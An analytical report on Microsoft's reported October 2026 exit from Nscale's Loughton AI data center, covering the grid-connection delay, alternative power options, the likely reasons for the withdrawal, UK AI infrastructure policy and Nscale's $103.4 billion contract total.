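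AI computing may suit such a connection better than most data center work. An operator can slow or pause model training and continue later, whereas a bank's payment system has to keep running. Electric Insights reports that a National Grid trial cut a data center's demand by a third within seconds, without disrupting critical calculations. The same cut at Loughton would reduce demand from 50 MW to about 33 MW. If the network required this for 200 hours a year, the site would lose less than 1% of its annual electricity.

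The network would still have to supply the other 33 MW at the busiest hour. A flexible connection can therefore cover a moderate shortfall but cannot replace a missing substation. A trial is also easier to arrange than a contract in which Microsoft, or another tenant, accepts that a third of its computing may stop at short notice. The technical work might take one to two years, but Nscale would first need a tenant to agree to those terms.

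### Batteries

Batteries could make those interruptions less of a problem. Nscale would need about 70 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage to replace 17 MW for four hours. British developers already build larger systems, such as Thurrock Storage in the south of Essex, which can deliver 300 MW and store 600 MWh. Nscale would probably need planning permission from the district council, which would consider noise and fire safety. Nscale could install the batteries within one to two years.

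Batteries cannot replace the connection, because they have to be charged. A 50 MW data center uses 1,200 MWh a day, so the whole Thurrock installation could run it for only twelve hours. With a 33 MW connection, Nscale could use batteries to keep all its machines running through a short evening peak only if it could recharge them afterward. The connection would have to allow more than 50 MW at night, or the data center would have to use less power. Batteries are therefore most useful if the network at Loughton is full for a few hours a day, and of little help if it has no spare capacity until the 2030s.

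### A private line from another power source

Nscale could avoid the crowded part of the public network by running its own cable from a power station. Supplying 50 MW would require a high-voltage cable, probably underground, with transformers at both ends. Nscale or its partner would need agreements with landowners, permission for the route and the roadworks, and either an electricity license or an exemption. A short route would probably take two to four years, and a long one could easily take until the public connection arrives.

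The source also has to run day and night. At Shotwick in North Wales, a 72 MW solar park supplies a paper mill through a private line. British solar panels average about 11% of their maximum output over a year, so Shotwick averages about 8 MW. To average 50 MW, Nscale would need around 450 MW of panels, plus another source for the night and most of the winter. There isn't room for that many panels around Langston Road.

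A gas-fired power station would be a better match. One at Brimsdown in Enfield, about 8 km west of Loughton, has a capacity of around 400 MW. A cable from there would have to cross the Lea valley and the edge of Epping Forest, and Nscale would need a second supply for when the plant is out of service. Nscale has not named any power station as a possible partner.

### Gas generation on the site

Nscale has reportedly approached a supplier about only one alternative, on-site gas. According to The Energy Mag, Nscale held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company that makes solid oxide fuel cells. These cells produce electricity through a high-temperature chemical reaction between natural gas and oxygen, without burning the gas in an engine or turbine. They emit less local air pollution than engines but still release carbon dioxide.

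To supply 50 MW at just over 50% efficiency, the fuel cells would need about 95 MW of gas at all times and would emit around 170,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Nscale would need a gas connection this large from Cadent, the local gas network company, and gas mains also have limited capacity. Nscale would also have to install more than 50 MW of cells, because without a grid connection it would need spares to cover failures and maintenance.

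That could create a planning problem. In England, a gas-fueled power station of more than 50 MW needs consent from the national government, which often takes two years or more, including preparation. The district council decides on smaller ones, so many developers of small power stations stop at 49.9 MW. A plant for the full 90 MW would be well above the limit. Nscale could stay below it, but would then have to run a smaller data center or do without spare capacity.

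Depending on the equipment, Nscale may also need an environmental permit and have to buy carbon allowances. People who opposed the larger building would almost certainly object to a gas plant next to the data center. If the decision reached the government, it would be awkward for ministers, who want 95% of Britain's electricity to be clean by 2030. The Next Web cites a forecast of about 83%.

Other developers face the same choice. The Daily Tribune reported that developers of more than 100 planned UK data centers were considering or preparing gas generation, in some cases as a permanent supply. Data Centre Review noted that Bloom already has fuel cells at a data center in Manchester. BCLP adds that developers have reasons beyond the grid to consider generating their own power, since on-site generation can also replace some of the diesel generators that most data centers keep for emergencies.

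Manufacturers can deliver fuel cells within months, but design, planning permission and the gas connection would probably extend the project to two or three years. If Nscale applied in early 2027, it might have power in 2029 or early 2030. The early 2030s date from UK Power Networks would then be only one to four years away, leaving Nscale little time to recover the cost of a plant it might later need only as a backup.

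## Microsoft's exit: what was reported and how it can be explained

The Telegraph published its report on Sunday, 18 October 2026. Reuters summarized it the same day in a story that The Express Tribune carried as *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). According to this summary, Microsoft had only recently ended the agreement, and The Telegraph gave no reason for Microsoft's decision.

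### The statements of October 2026

Microsoft made no public comment on the first day. An early version of the Reuters story, published by KSL late that morning, British time, as *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports*, reported that Microsoft had not immediately responded to questions outside business hours. By the evening, Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined to comment. Microsoft had not commented to The Telegraph either, and Bloomberg got no immediate response, according to Dina.

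Nscale responded that its relationship with Microsoft was "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem had no impact on its other contracts.

Microsoft confirmed the exit on Monday, 19 October, according to an AFP story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). A Microsoft spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Two days later Patrizio published a slightly longer version of the statement, in which Microsoft also mentioned its work with Nscale on digital infrastructure and AI growth around the world, but neither version mentions electricity.

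A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton accounted for only a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale. Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI data center problem isn't AI, it's electricity* cites the Telegraph as reporting that Microsoft accounted for over 40% of Nscale's $103 billion in contracted revenue. That share matches the $43.8 billion of Microsoft agreements in Nscale's S-1.

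Nscale had investors to reassure, but its statement covered only the effect of the grid problem on existing contracts. Microsoft's decision to turn down its option on another 700 MW in Texas, which became public on 5 November, did not contradict either company's October statement, since an option is not yet a contract for capacity. Neither statement had promised that Microsoft's business with Nscale would keep growing.

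### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has said when Microsoft made the decision, which part of the contract it used or whether either side paid the other.

Knowing when Microsoft withdrew would help explain why. The wait until the 2030s became public only in late September, so if Microsoft left in October, it almost certainly knew about the wait. If it left in early summer, it may have been reacting to a shorter delay or to something else. The date also matters for Nscale's contract total, published on 18 September.

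Knowing which contract clause Microsoft used would be even more informative. A customer that rents capacity in an unfinished data center usually wants a long-stop date, a deadline after which it can leave without paying if the supplier hasn't delivered. But Nscale was due to start service at Loughton in the first quarter of 2027, so it had not missed the delivery date in October 2026, and Microsoft probably needed another way to leave. The contract may have set earlier deadlines, such as one for a confirmed grid connection, or allowed Microsoft to leave once it was clear that Nscale would be late. It may also have let Microsoft leave at any time for a fee, or the two companies may have agreed to end it.

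An earlier deadline for the grid connection would be clear evidence that Microsoft left because of power. If Microsoft paid a fee, it probably wanted to leave for reasons of its own. Nscale may instead have had to return an advance payment or compensate Microsoft for the delay.

Many outlets nevertheless named a cause in their headlines. Collins wrote that Microsoft had left "over power supply concerns", and Patrizio "over electricity delays". Eastern Eye's *Why Microsoft Is Abandoning Plans for a UK AI Data Centre* (2026) also had a second title that gave power shortages as the reason. DCD was more careful and called the data center only "delayed". In his article, Patrizio goes further than the headline and says that the grid delay made the original schedule unworkable for Microsoft. That is a reasonable inference, but it isn't in the statement Microsoft gave him.

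The Guardian's report may be better evidence. According to Windows Central, The Guardian reported that Microsoft withdrew because of concerns about the grid. That would largely settle the question if it came from someone who knew about the decision, but Windows Central does not mention a source.

### The power date

The wait for power is the most likely main reason for Microsoft's exit. With a connection in 2030 or later, Microsoft would have received its GPUs at least three years late. Its known agreements with Nscale end in 2033 at the latest. If the Loughton contract had a similar end date, Microsoft would have had the GPUs for three years at most, and possibly only a few months.

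Microsoft's choice of which site to drop also fits the grid explanation. Wheatley wrote on the day of the report that Microsoft's other projects with Nscale, in Texas, Portugal and Norway, were all still believed to be on track. As far as has been reported, Loughton was the only one of the four original sites where the network company had delayed the power by years, and the only one Microsoft gave up. Nscale also answered questions about the exit by talking about the grid, which suggests that it saw the two as connected. However, Nscale had an interest in this explanation, because a shortage on the public network reflects less badly on it than a dissatisfied customer would.

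The delay explains why Nscale could not carry out the contract as planned, but it doesn't fully explain why Microsoft ended it instead of moving the start date. A tenant that pays only for delivered capacity loses little by waiting, and Microsoft might have welcomed 50 MW near London in 2031.

Even so, waiting would have required Microsoft to commit to capacity four or five years ahead, without knowing which chips it would want or what they would cost to rent. Nscale would have wanted a firm commitment because it needed one to borrow money for the building. Microsoft could also expect to find space at Loughton later, since a site without power is unlikely to fill quickly. Microsoft therefore probably lost little by leaving, unless it had to pay a large fee.

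Microsoft did not mention electricity, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Blaming the grid would have been convenient, because it would not have implied criticism of Nscale or doubt about demand for AI. But large companies often avoid giving reasons for ending a contract, partly because the other side could use them in a later dispute.

### Other sites and Microsoft's own buildings

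Microsoft may have wanted to put its money into better sites. In April, months before the exit, Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft had expanded its agreement with Nscale at Narvik, Norway, to take over capacity that Nscale had set aside for OpenAI. According to a source quoted by CNBC, OpenAI had wanted about half of the 230 MW campus but had not closed a deal. Half would be about 115 MW, more than twice the first phase at Loughton.

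In March Nscale had announced plans with Microsoft for a campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Its press release, distributed by AAP, described staged deliveries of Vera Rubin chips from late 2027. The campus was to have a microgrid, a local power system that can run separately from the public network, so it would depend much less on a grid connection. Dina describes Microsoft's commitment there as a letter of intent, which normally leaves both sides free to withdraw, so it is weaker evidence than the Narvik agreement.

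These sites promised power sooner than Loughton, and to that extent a preference for them is part of the same explanation as the power date. It would be a separate reason only if Microsoft would have left Loughton even with electricity arriving in 2027. The order of events makes this less likely. When Microsoft took the extra capacity at Narvik, Nscale was still promising to open Loughton in the second quarter of 2027, and Microsoft apparently kept both, which suggests that it wanted Narvik in addition to Loughton.

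Norway is also an imperfect substitute for Essex. Microsoft can train models in either place, but a hospital or government department that wants its data to stay in Britain can't use machines in Narvik. To serve these customers, Microsoft would need another British site, and it plans one in Leeds. Windows Central links that site to a $5.4 billion investment and says more than 41,000 people oppose it. Microsoft intends to go ahead despite the protests, so leaving Loughton was evidently not part of a general retreat from building in Britain.

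Microsoft is also expanding quickly, adding 24 data centers in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on its results. But the figure does not show how many of these Microsoft owns and how many it leases, and the company's recent spending doesn't suggest that it is replacing rented data centers with its own.

凤凰网's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), another Chinese report on the results, put short-lived assets, mainly chips, at about 75% of capital spending in that quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings therefore fell from roughly $17 billion to $11 billion, even though total spending rose. One quarter can be misleading, because large construction payments and leases don't arrive evenly. Still, a company moving from rented sites into its own buildings would normally spend more on buildings.

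### The terms of the contract

Price or other terms may have contributed to Microsoft's withdrawal, although no outlet has reported a dispute about them. After Nscale switched its plan from GB300 to Vera Rubin chips, the companies would have had to agree on a new price and probably a new number of chips, because a newer chip does more work but costs more.

Equipment costs were also rising. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that the September quarter's spending included higher memory and storage costs. Nscale has to buy similar components and presumably wanted Microsoft to bear some of the increase. At a rough estimate of $120,000 per GPU over the life of the contract, a 10% price rise at Loughton would have cost Microsoft about $280 million.

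Electricity could also have been a problem. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI blamed high energy costs when it withdrew earlier in 2026 from a British project with Nscale and Nvidia. If Nscale had offered to start sooner by generating power from gas on the site, someone would have had to pay for the fuel, equipment and carbon allowances. Microsoft might have found that unattractive even if it meant the machines would be ready before 2030.

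Microsoft may also have wanted a different kind of contract. For West Virginia, Nscale announced a multi-year computing service together with a long-term lease of the data center. The lease could let Microsoft keep the building and its power supply after the first chips were out of date, and perhaps install its own hardware. The Express Tribune reported in October that Microsoft was preparing a huge deployment of its own AI chips, partly to save money. If the Loughton agreement covered only the rental of Nvidia machines, it would have given Microsoft less for the long term. The companies have not published the terms for Loughton, so this comparison is speculative.

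Microsoft signed further agreements with Nscale as late as April 2026, so a general disagreement over prices is unlikely. A disagreement about Loughton alone is more plausible, because delaying the start by several years would have reopened almost every part of the contract. The two companies may well have discussed a later start and failed to agree on terms, in which case both the terms and the date power would be available would have contributed to the exit.

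### Microsoft's need for capacity

Of the possible explanations, a fall in Microsoft's need for computing would be the most serious for Nscale, because it would affect the other sites too. Microsoft's results for the quarter to 30 September, published on 28 October 2026, are the best available test of whether that need has fallen.

Some figures do suggest caution. Capital spending was $45.2 billion, below the $50.67 billion analysts had expected, according to 凤凰网. Microsoft also said that finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases, made up a smaller share of the total. Companies often use these leases for data centers built by others, so a lasting fall could mean that Microsoft was taking on fewer such sites. But a company normally records a finance lease when it can start using the building, which may be years after signing, so a low figure for one quarter shows little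 about Microsoft's decisions in 2026.

Spending was still 30% higher than a year earlier. 陆 reported that Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion in all of 2026. On that forecast, it would spend more than $95 billion in the second half of the year, compared with about $75 billion in the first. 凤凰网 gave Microsoft's earlier forecast for the year as $175 billion. If both forecasts cover the same twelve months, Microsoft had lowered its plan by only about 3%, which late deliveries could easily explain.

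Demand was growing faster than spending. Revenue from Azure, which Loughton was meant to serve, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. In July, Microsoft had forecast growth of about 45%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026), though that figure excluded exchange-rate effects. Business customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year earlier. Much of that increase may come from OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, so the increase is weaker evidence of broad demand than Azure's current sales.

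On the earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that the number of customers using credits under usage-based billing for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had grown by more than 75% in the quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Credit use for AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, had more than doubled. Microsoft chose which figures to present to investors, and they don't translate directly into megawatts because newer chips can each handle more requests. But 凤凰网 also notes that a shortage of computing power had held back the company's AI business for several years. A company short of computing power would not normally give up 50 MW because of excess capacity.

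Loughton is too small to noticeably affect these totals. If Microsoft had paid a little under $3 billion over five years, the annual cost would have been less than $600 million, or about 0.3% of its planned capital spending for 2026. The optional 700 MW in Texas is better evidence that Microsoft wanted less capacity than it had once considered, because it was fourteen times the size of Loughton's first phase. But Microsoft may have found the price or timing of the Texas option unattractive, and around the same time it was taking over OpenAI's intended share of Narvik.

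Microsoft had dropped far more capacity before. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that it had canceled leases with at least two data center operators in the United States, totaling "a couple of hundreds of megawatts". Silicon UK's *Microsoft Cancels Data Centre Leases In AI Shift* reported that Microsoft also appeared to have moved much of its planned international spending back to the United States. The next month, the same analysts put the total at about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Silicon UK reported that this total included leases Microsoft had only deferred.

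TD Cowen concluded that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it expected to need for AI, partly because it had decided not to take on some of OpenAI's training work. Microsoft did not reduce its overall budget. Capacity Media's *Microsoft cancels AI data centre leases amid oversupply concerns* noted that the company had recently reaffirmed a plan to invest $80 billion in AI data centers.

Any surplus did not last long. By October 2025 Microsoft had signed its first four agreements with Nscale, including the one for Loughton. Its capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 was about $35 billion, more than two fifths of that $80 billion plan. Microsoft had dropped about forty times Loughton's initial capacity and was looking for more within the year, so its exit from one delayed site is very weak evidence of how much computing it needs.

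## Loughton's place in Britain's AI infrastructure plans

In January 2025, the month Nscale announced its purchase of the Loughton site, the British government adopted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Ministers promised in it to expand the country's "sovereign compute capacity" at least 20-fold by 2030. Compute is the processing power that AI needs. The plan also called for British companies that could become "national champions", according to Computer Weekly, and the government soon began to treat Nscale as one.

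### The computing targets

In July 2025, the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* set separate goals for public and private computing. For public computing, the government plans to spend more than £1 billion expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers, public bodies and start-ups can apply to use. Its capacity would rise from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

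The government forecast that Britain would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data center capacity by 2030, three times the data center capacity it had in 2025. It expected private companies to build most of this. The estimate was not based on a list of sites, but ministers have since used it as a target.

Loughton's first 50 MW would have been about 0.8% of the 6 GW, and the full 90 MW would have been 1.5%. If all of the roughly 2 GW of existing capacity were suitable for AI, developers would need to add only 4 GW, and 50 MW would be 1.25% of that. But the roadmap describes most existing data centers as unsuitable for intensive AI work, so 0.8% is probably closer. To add even 4 GW between July 2025 and the end of 2030, developers would have to complete a site of Loughton's initial size about every 25 days.

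The site looks much larger when measured by computing power. Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 0.72 exaFLOPS for the 8-bit calculations common in AI, so the 320 racks planned for Loughton would have provided about 230 exaFLOPS. The government seems to use the same measure for its own machines. If so, Loughton would have had eleven times the capacity of the whole AI Research Resource in 2025, and more than half of the government's target for that resource in 2030. Real work rarely reaches these peak ratings, but they help explain why ministers gave so much attention to a 50 MW site.

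### AI Growth Zones and why Loughton was outside them

The government's main tool for reaching 6 GW is the AI Growth Zone, an area where data center developers get special help with power and planning. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (November 2025), the UK government promised mechanisms to reserve grid capacity for zone projects at a particular connection point and to give them priority when another project leaves the queue. It also said that a new government service would help zone developers find engineering solutions to delays, and that it would look for ways to let them build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The government estimated that together these measures could shorten the wait for power by up to five years.

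Data centers in some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027. The maximum discount is £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. At the Scottish rate, a site using 50 MW continuously would save about £10.5 million a year. The government offers these discounts in the north because data centers there can use wind power that the grid sometimes cannot carry to customers farther south. A data center near London adds to demand in the south.

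The government offered local councils a team of planning specialists and said it could protect land for zones or take over difficult planning decisions. It promised up to £5 million per zone to encourage local businesses and communities to use AI. Councils in England will keep all the growth in business property taxes in the zones for 25 years. The National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, both state-backed, would also consider lending to or investing in zone projects alongside private companies.

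By January 2026 the UK government listed five zones: Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, credited them with attracting £28.2 billion of investment. Loughton was not one of the zones. It was also far too small for the program's main aim, a group of sites able to supply at least 500 MW each by 2030, and it was in a region where the grid was already crowded.

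Zone status might have brought the power date forward considerably, though it would have made little difference to planning permission, which Nscale obtained anyway. If Nscale had received the full five-year reduction, a connection due in the early 2030s could have come in the late 2020s instead. That is the best case, since priority for spare capacity is of little use if the local substation has none. A government delivery unit can also help zone projects find customers ("offtake"), which would have been useful to Loughton after Microsoft left.

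### The pledges of September 2025

Loughton's place in national policy came mainly from an agreement with the United States. On 16 September 2025, ahead of President Trump's state visit, the two governments announced the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The UK government's announcement, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, also listed £31 billion of company investments in British technology, including £22 billion from Microsoft, about 70% of the total.

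In the press release, the government named Loughton as the site of the UK's largest AI supercomputer. Nvidia planned to install 120,000 GPUs across the country with its partners. Nscale was to provide up to 60,000 of them, or more exactly up to 58,640 (Nscale, 2025). The 23,040 GPUs for Loughton were about 39% of Nscale's British commitment and 19% of Nvidia's planned total.

The Loughton project does not seem to have received public money. The press release describes it as private investment and mentions no grant, loan or guarantee. The government's help was mostly political. Ministers promoted the project and reportedly wrote to the district council in support of it.

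Taxpayers therefore had little money at risk when Microsoft left, but the government also had no obvious way to make it stay. The rental agreement was between Microsoft and Nscale, so only Nscale could have claimed compensation under it. When an MP asked about construction contracts in March 2026, the technology minister referred the question to the private investor. As a large Microsoft customer, the government could in theory have pressed the company to stay, but there is no public sign that it tried.

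Microsoft can also fulfill its wider $30 billion pledge without Loughton. According to TelecomTV's *US tech giants underpin UK's digital infrastructure future*, the half set aside for capital spending was to pay for expanding Microsoft's own data centers and for the Nscale supercomputer. If the Loughton contract was worth a little under $3 billion, it would have been at most a fifth of the capital spending and a tenth of the total. Microsoft could spend that amount on other British sites. The other half covers the cost of running Microsoft's UK business, which is very hard for outsiders to check.

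Some of the money would probably have come without the agreement between the two governments. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told a UK parliamentary committee that the deal "was helpful in focusing our attention". He described the company's 2025 pledge as the latest in a long series of investments in Britain over nearly 45 years. This suggests that the deal encouraged Microsoft to organize and announce its plans, and perhaps to enlarge them, but didn't bind it to any particular site.

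### Whether Loughton was "sovereign"

Keir Starmer, prime minister when the deal was announced, called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", according to BNN Bloomberg. Nscale had described itself as the UK's only provider of sovereign AI infrastructure covering everything from buildings to software. In its compute roadmap, the government said it wanted sovereign infrastructure to protect sensitive data, direct computing toward national priorities and withstand disruption abroad, aims that Loughton would have met only in part.

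Data at Loughton would have been stored in Britain, in a building owned by a British company and subject to British law, which could matter to a hospital or a government department. However, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) notes that the site was to carry capacity for Microsoft's Azure. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. Microsoft could challenge such an order, but a British tenant with no American parent would be much less exposed to one.

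The government would have had even less control over how the machines were used. Microsoft would have chosen the customers and set the prices, and the September press release mentions no capacity reserved for British researchers or public services. By contrast, the government guarantees computing time on the AI Research Resource to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. The 20-fold target for "sovereign" capacity refers to this public system, so the government would have counted Loughton toward the 6 GW but not toward that target.

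The Loughton data center would also have depended on American technology. Nvidia designs the chips and much of the software that runs on them, and the US government can restrict their export. Chips already installed in Essex would presumably have kept working during a dispute or a shortage, which is an advantage over renting machines abroad. But they would have needed spare parts, software updates and, after some years, replacements.

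The government does not claim that Britain can do without foreign suppliers. Its Growth Zones paper called its approach "pragmatic not isolationist" and said that allies could host some of the country's AI work. But HM Treasury's policy paper *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) warned against being "reliant almost entirely on other countries" as AI becomes important to health care and defense. On this view, a data center in Essex is useful even with American chips and an American tenant, because it gives the government more options in a crisis than the same machines in Texas. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, made a similar argument about industry in the September announcement, saying that his company was showing how Britain could be "makers, not takers" of AI.

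Critics doubted that deals of this kind would make Britain more independent. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defense and security think tank RUSI, called the investments a win for the government's AI ambitions. But it warned that courting large American technology companies could increase British dependence on them and weaken the country's power to regulate them.

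Computer Weekly questioned whether Nscale was as British as the government suggested. In January 2025 the government had called it "one of the UK's leading AI companies" and a "home-grown" success. Nscale was then about eight months old and did not have to file its first accounts for another eight months. Of the seven directors later listed on the company register, four lived in the United States. Most of Nscale's data center capacity was in Norway, and it had grown out of a company founded in Australia. In March 2026 Nscale added Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive, to its board, according to Ingham. The directors' nationalities are weak evidence either way, because what matters in a crisis is which government can give the company orders.

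Microsoft's exit supports the critics' argument about control. An American company decided to leave what the prime minister had called a "sovereign" data center, and the British government apparently had no part in the decision, so "domestic" would have been a more accurate description. British ownership still helped, because Nscale kept the land and the planning permission and could offer the site to a British tenant. But it gave Nscale no advantage in getting electricity, and the same grid delay would have held up a project with a British tenant and British chips.

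### What happened to the other projects

The September 2025 announcements included several other data center projects, which have had mixed results. The table compares Loughton with three of them.

| Project | Promise in September 2025 | Latest known status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton (Nscale and Microsoft) | 23,040 GPUs, 50 MW at first | Microsoft has left, no opening date | grid connection, no announced tenant |
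| Stargate UK (Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia) | up to 8,000 GPUs for OpenAI at first, or about 17 MW at Loughton's power per chip | OpenAI paused it in April 2026 | energy costs and regulation, according to OpenAI |
| Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire (Google) | part of a £5 billion investment over two years | opened in September 2025 | none reported |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland (CoreWeave and DataVita) | part of a £1.5 billion investment by CoreWeave | Growth Zone, with £300 million of further investment in August 2026 | none reported |

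Stargate UK is the closest comparison, because Nscale was again the supplier and an American company was the intended customer. OpenAI was to run its models on machines in Britain, some of them at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, in the North East Growth Zone. According to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, OpenAI had committed only to exploring a lease of up to 8,000 chips. Computer Weekly reported that the project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government. Such documents usually state the parties' intentions without legally binding them.

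On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK (Reuters, *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs*, 2026). Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone ahead with the chip lease. OpenAI said it was still exploring the project and would move forward when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment (Computing, *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*).

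One regulatory issue was copyright. In March the government had dropped a proposal that would have let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners objected. The decision may have mattered to OpenAI, but it had little to do with whether a data center near Newcastle could run existing models.

Energy costs are a more direct problem for a data center, but they probably don't explain the whole decision. The government had announced electricity discounts for the North East zone five months earlier. OpenAI had also failed to complete its deal with Nscale at Narvik, where hydroelectric power is relatively cheap. Computer Weekly suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the pause. OpenAI may have wanted less capacity from Nscale, or found better terms elsewhere.

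Loughton and OpenAI's first 8,000 GPUs together made up 31,040 of the 58,640 GPUs that Nscale had promised for Britain, so more than half of that commitment no longer has its intended customer. According to Computer Weekly, Nscale also planned in January 2025 to start building several modular data centers in the UK later that year. In its October 2026 statement, Nscale referred to "other expansion sites in the UK" without naming any, so it is unclear whether these are the same projects.

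Google's data center at Waltham Cross is about 9 km from Loughton. Its opening shows that a large site on this side of London can get power, at least if the developer starts early enough. Google announced the project in January 2024, a year before Nscale bought its land, and could pay for the building without first finding a tenant.

In Lanarkshire, CoreWeave is working with the Scottish data center company DataVita. The government expects the AI Growth Zone there to use a new microgrid, which could make it less dependent on the public network. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reported that the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. The added investment is encouraging but doesn't show how much AI capacity is running there.

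The large investment figures for the zones also call for some caution. In September 2025 the government said that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion, including £10 billion from funds run by the investment company Blackstone. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that the technology department called that figure an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so companies had not committed the money. Ten large data centers in the region had also received planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

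EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report and is a critic of the program, but the department's own explanation of the £20 billion is good evidence. The zone may still help the developers get power or finance sooner, but it did not create all of the projects whose value the government announced with it. Similarly, the Loughton data center project predated the September 2025 deal, having received outline planning permission in 2024.

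### The political response to Microsoft's exit

Reports of Microsoft's exit included statements from Microsoft and Nscale but apparently none from ministers, opposition parties or industry groups. AFP, in a story published by BNN Bloomberg, gave its own assessment that the exit was a blow to Britain's AI ambitions.

Politicians had been quicker to respond when OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, called that decision a "wake-up call" and urged ministers to address energy prices and infrastructure gaps, Computing reported. Her criticism would also have applied to Loughton, where the infrastructure problem was even clearer.

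The response in October may have been quieter for several reasons. The grid delay had been public for months, so Microsoft's decision may not have surprised anyone who followed the project. Starmer had also left office, and his successor, Andy Burnham, had less reason to defend a project that Starmer had promoted. The opposition had no simple position to take either, because Neil Hudson, the Conservative MP for the area, had supported residents who campaigned against the data center.

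The new government did not change its general policy. In September, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham would not support a pause on new data centers. It also described a report in which Verdant expected them to create only a quarter of the jobs projected by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. On 8 November, three weeks after Microsoft's withdrawal, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reported that the growth minister had described data centers as "essential infrastructure".

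The most detailed policy statement after the exit was the Treasury's Data Centre Covenant, a general policy paper published on 28 October and not a reply to Microsoft. The Treasury repeated that Britain would need 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, a figure it did not lower after Loughton lost its tenant. Under the covenant, "strategic" data centers would qualify for further government help only if they covered the energy costs they create, made credible commitments for the grid capacity they request and agreed a plan for investment in the local community.

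New facilities should also have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning the whole site uses no more than 1.3 times as much power as its computers. Loughton could probably have met that standard. If 50 MW was the limit for the whole site and the racks needed 42 to 45 MW, the ratio at full load would have been between 1.1 and 1.2.

The Covenant could give the government more influence over future projects than it had at Loughton, because the government could refuse to help a developer that did not meet the conditions. But most of the published conditions concern the developer's conduct, such as its energy use and community payments. A tenant like Microsoft could still leave under its own contract, and the government would have to rely on the developer to find a replacement.

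## What the $103.4 billion counts and when customers must pay

Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted customer commitments in its S-1, one month before Microsoft's exit from Loughton became public. This is the amount customers would pay over several years if Nscale delivered everything it had sold them. On 31 August 2026, the date of the count, only about one-fortieth of it was for capacity already running. Nscale had $33 million of revenue in 2025 and was asking investors to value the company largely on these commitments.

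### What Nscale includes

Nscale reports total contract value (TCV), the amount that customers are due to pay over the life of their signed contracts. Active TCV covers capacity already in service, and contracted TCV covers capacity that Nscale still has to deliver. The S-1 listed $2.6 billion in active TCV and $103.4 billion in active and contracted TCV combined, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Contracted TCV was therefore $100.8 billion.

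Nscale adds a contract's full value to TCV as soon as both sides have signed, The Next Web noted, which can be years before the first chip starts running. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $100 million a year for five years at a site due to open in two years. TCV rises by $500 million at signing and doesn't change during construction, even if the developer falls behind. When the site opens, the $500 million moves from contracted to active. TCV therefore measures what Nscale has sold, so a site without electricity can add as much to it as a finished one.

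Nscale also reported 1.37 GW of active and contracted computing capacity on 31 August. The $103.4 billion is for this capacity, or about $75 million per megawatt. Two other figures are easy to confuse with it. In March, Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reported a development pipeline of more than 1.3 GW, which can include sites that have no customer yet. In the S-1, Nscale listed 10 GW of potential power capacity at sites it owns or controls for the long term. Much of that is at the West Virginia campus, which is planned for 8 GW in all, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, a Chinese report on the filing.

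TCV apparently excludes looser commitments such as letters of intent. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reported that Microsoft withdrew from one for the West Virginia campus during the summer. Nscale's total should not have included that letter, so losing it would not have reduced the total.

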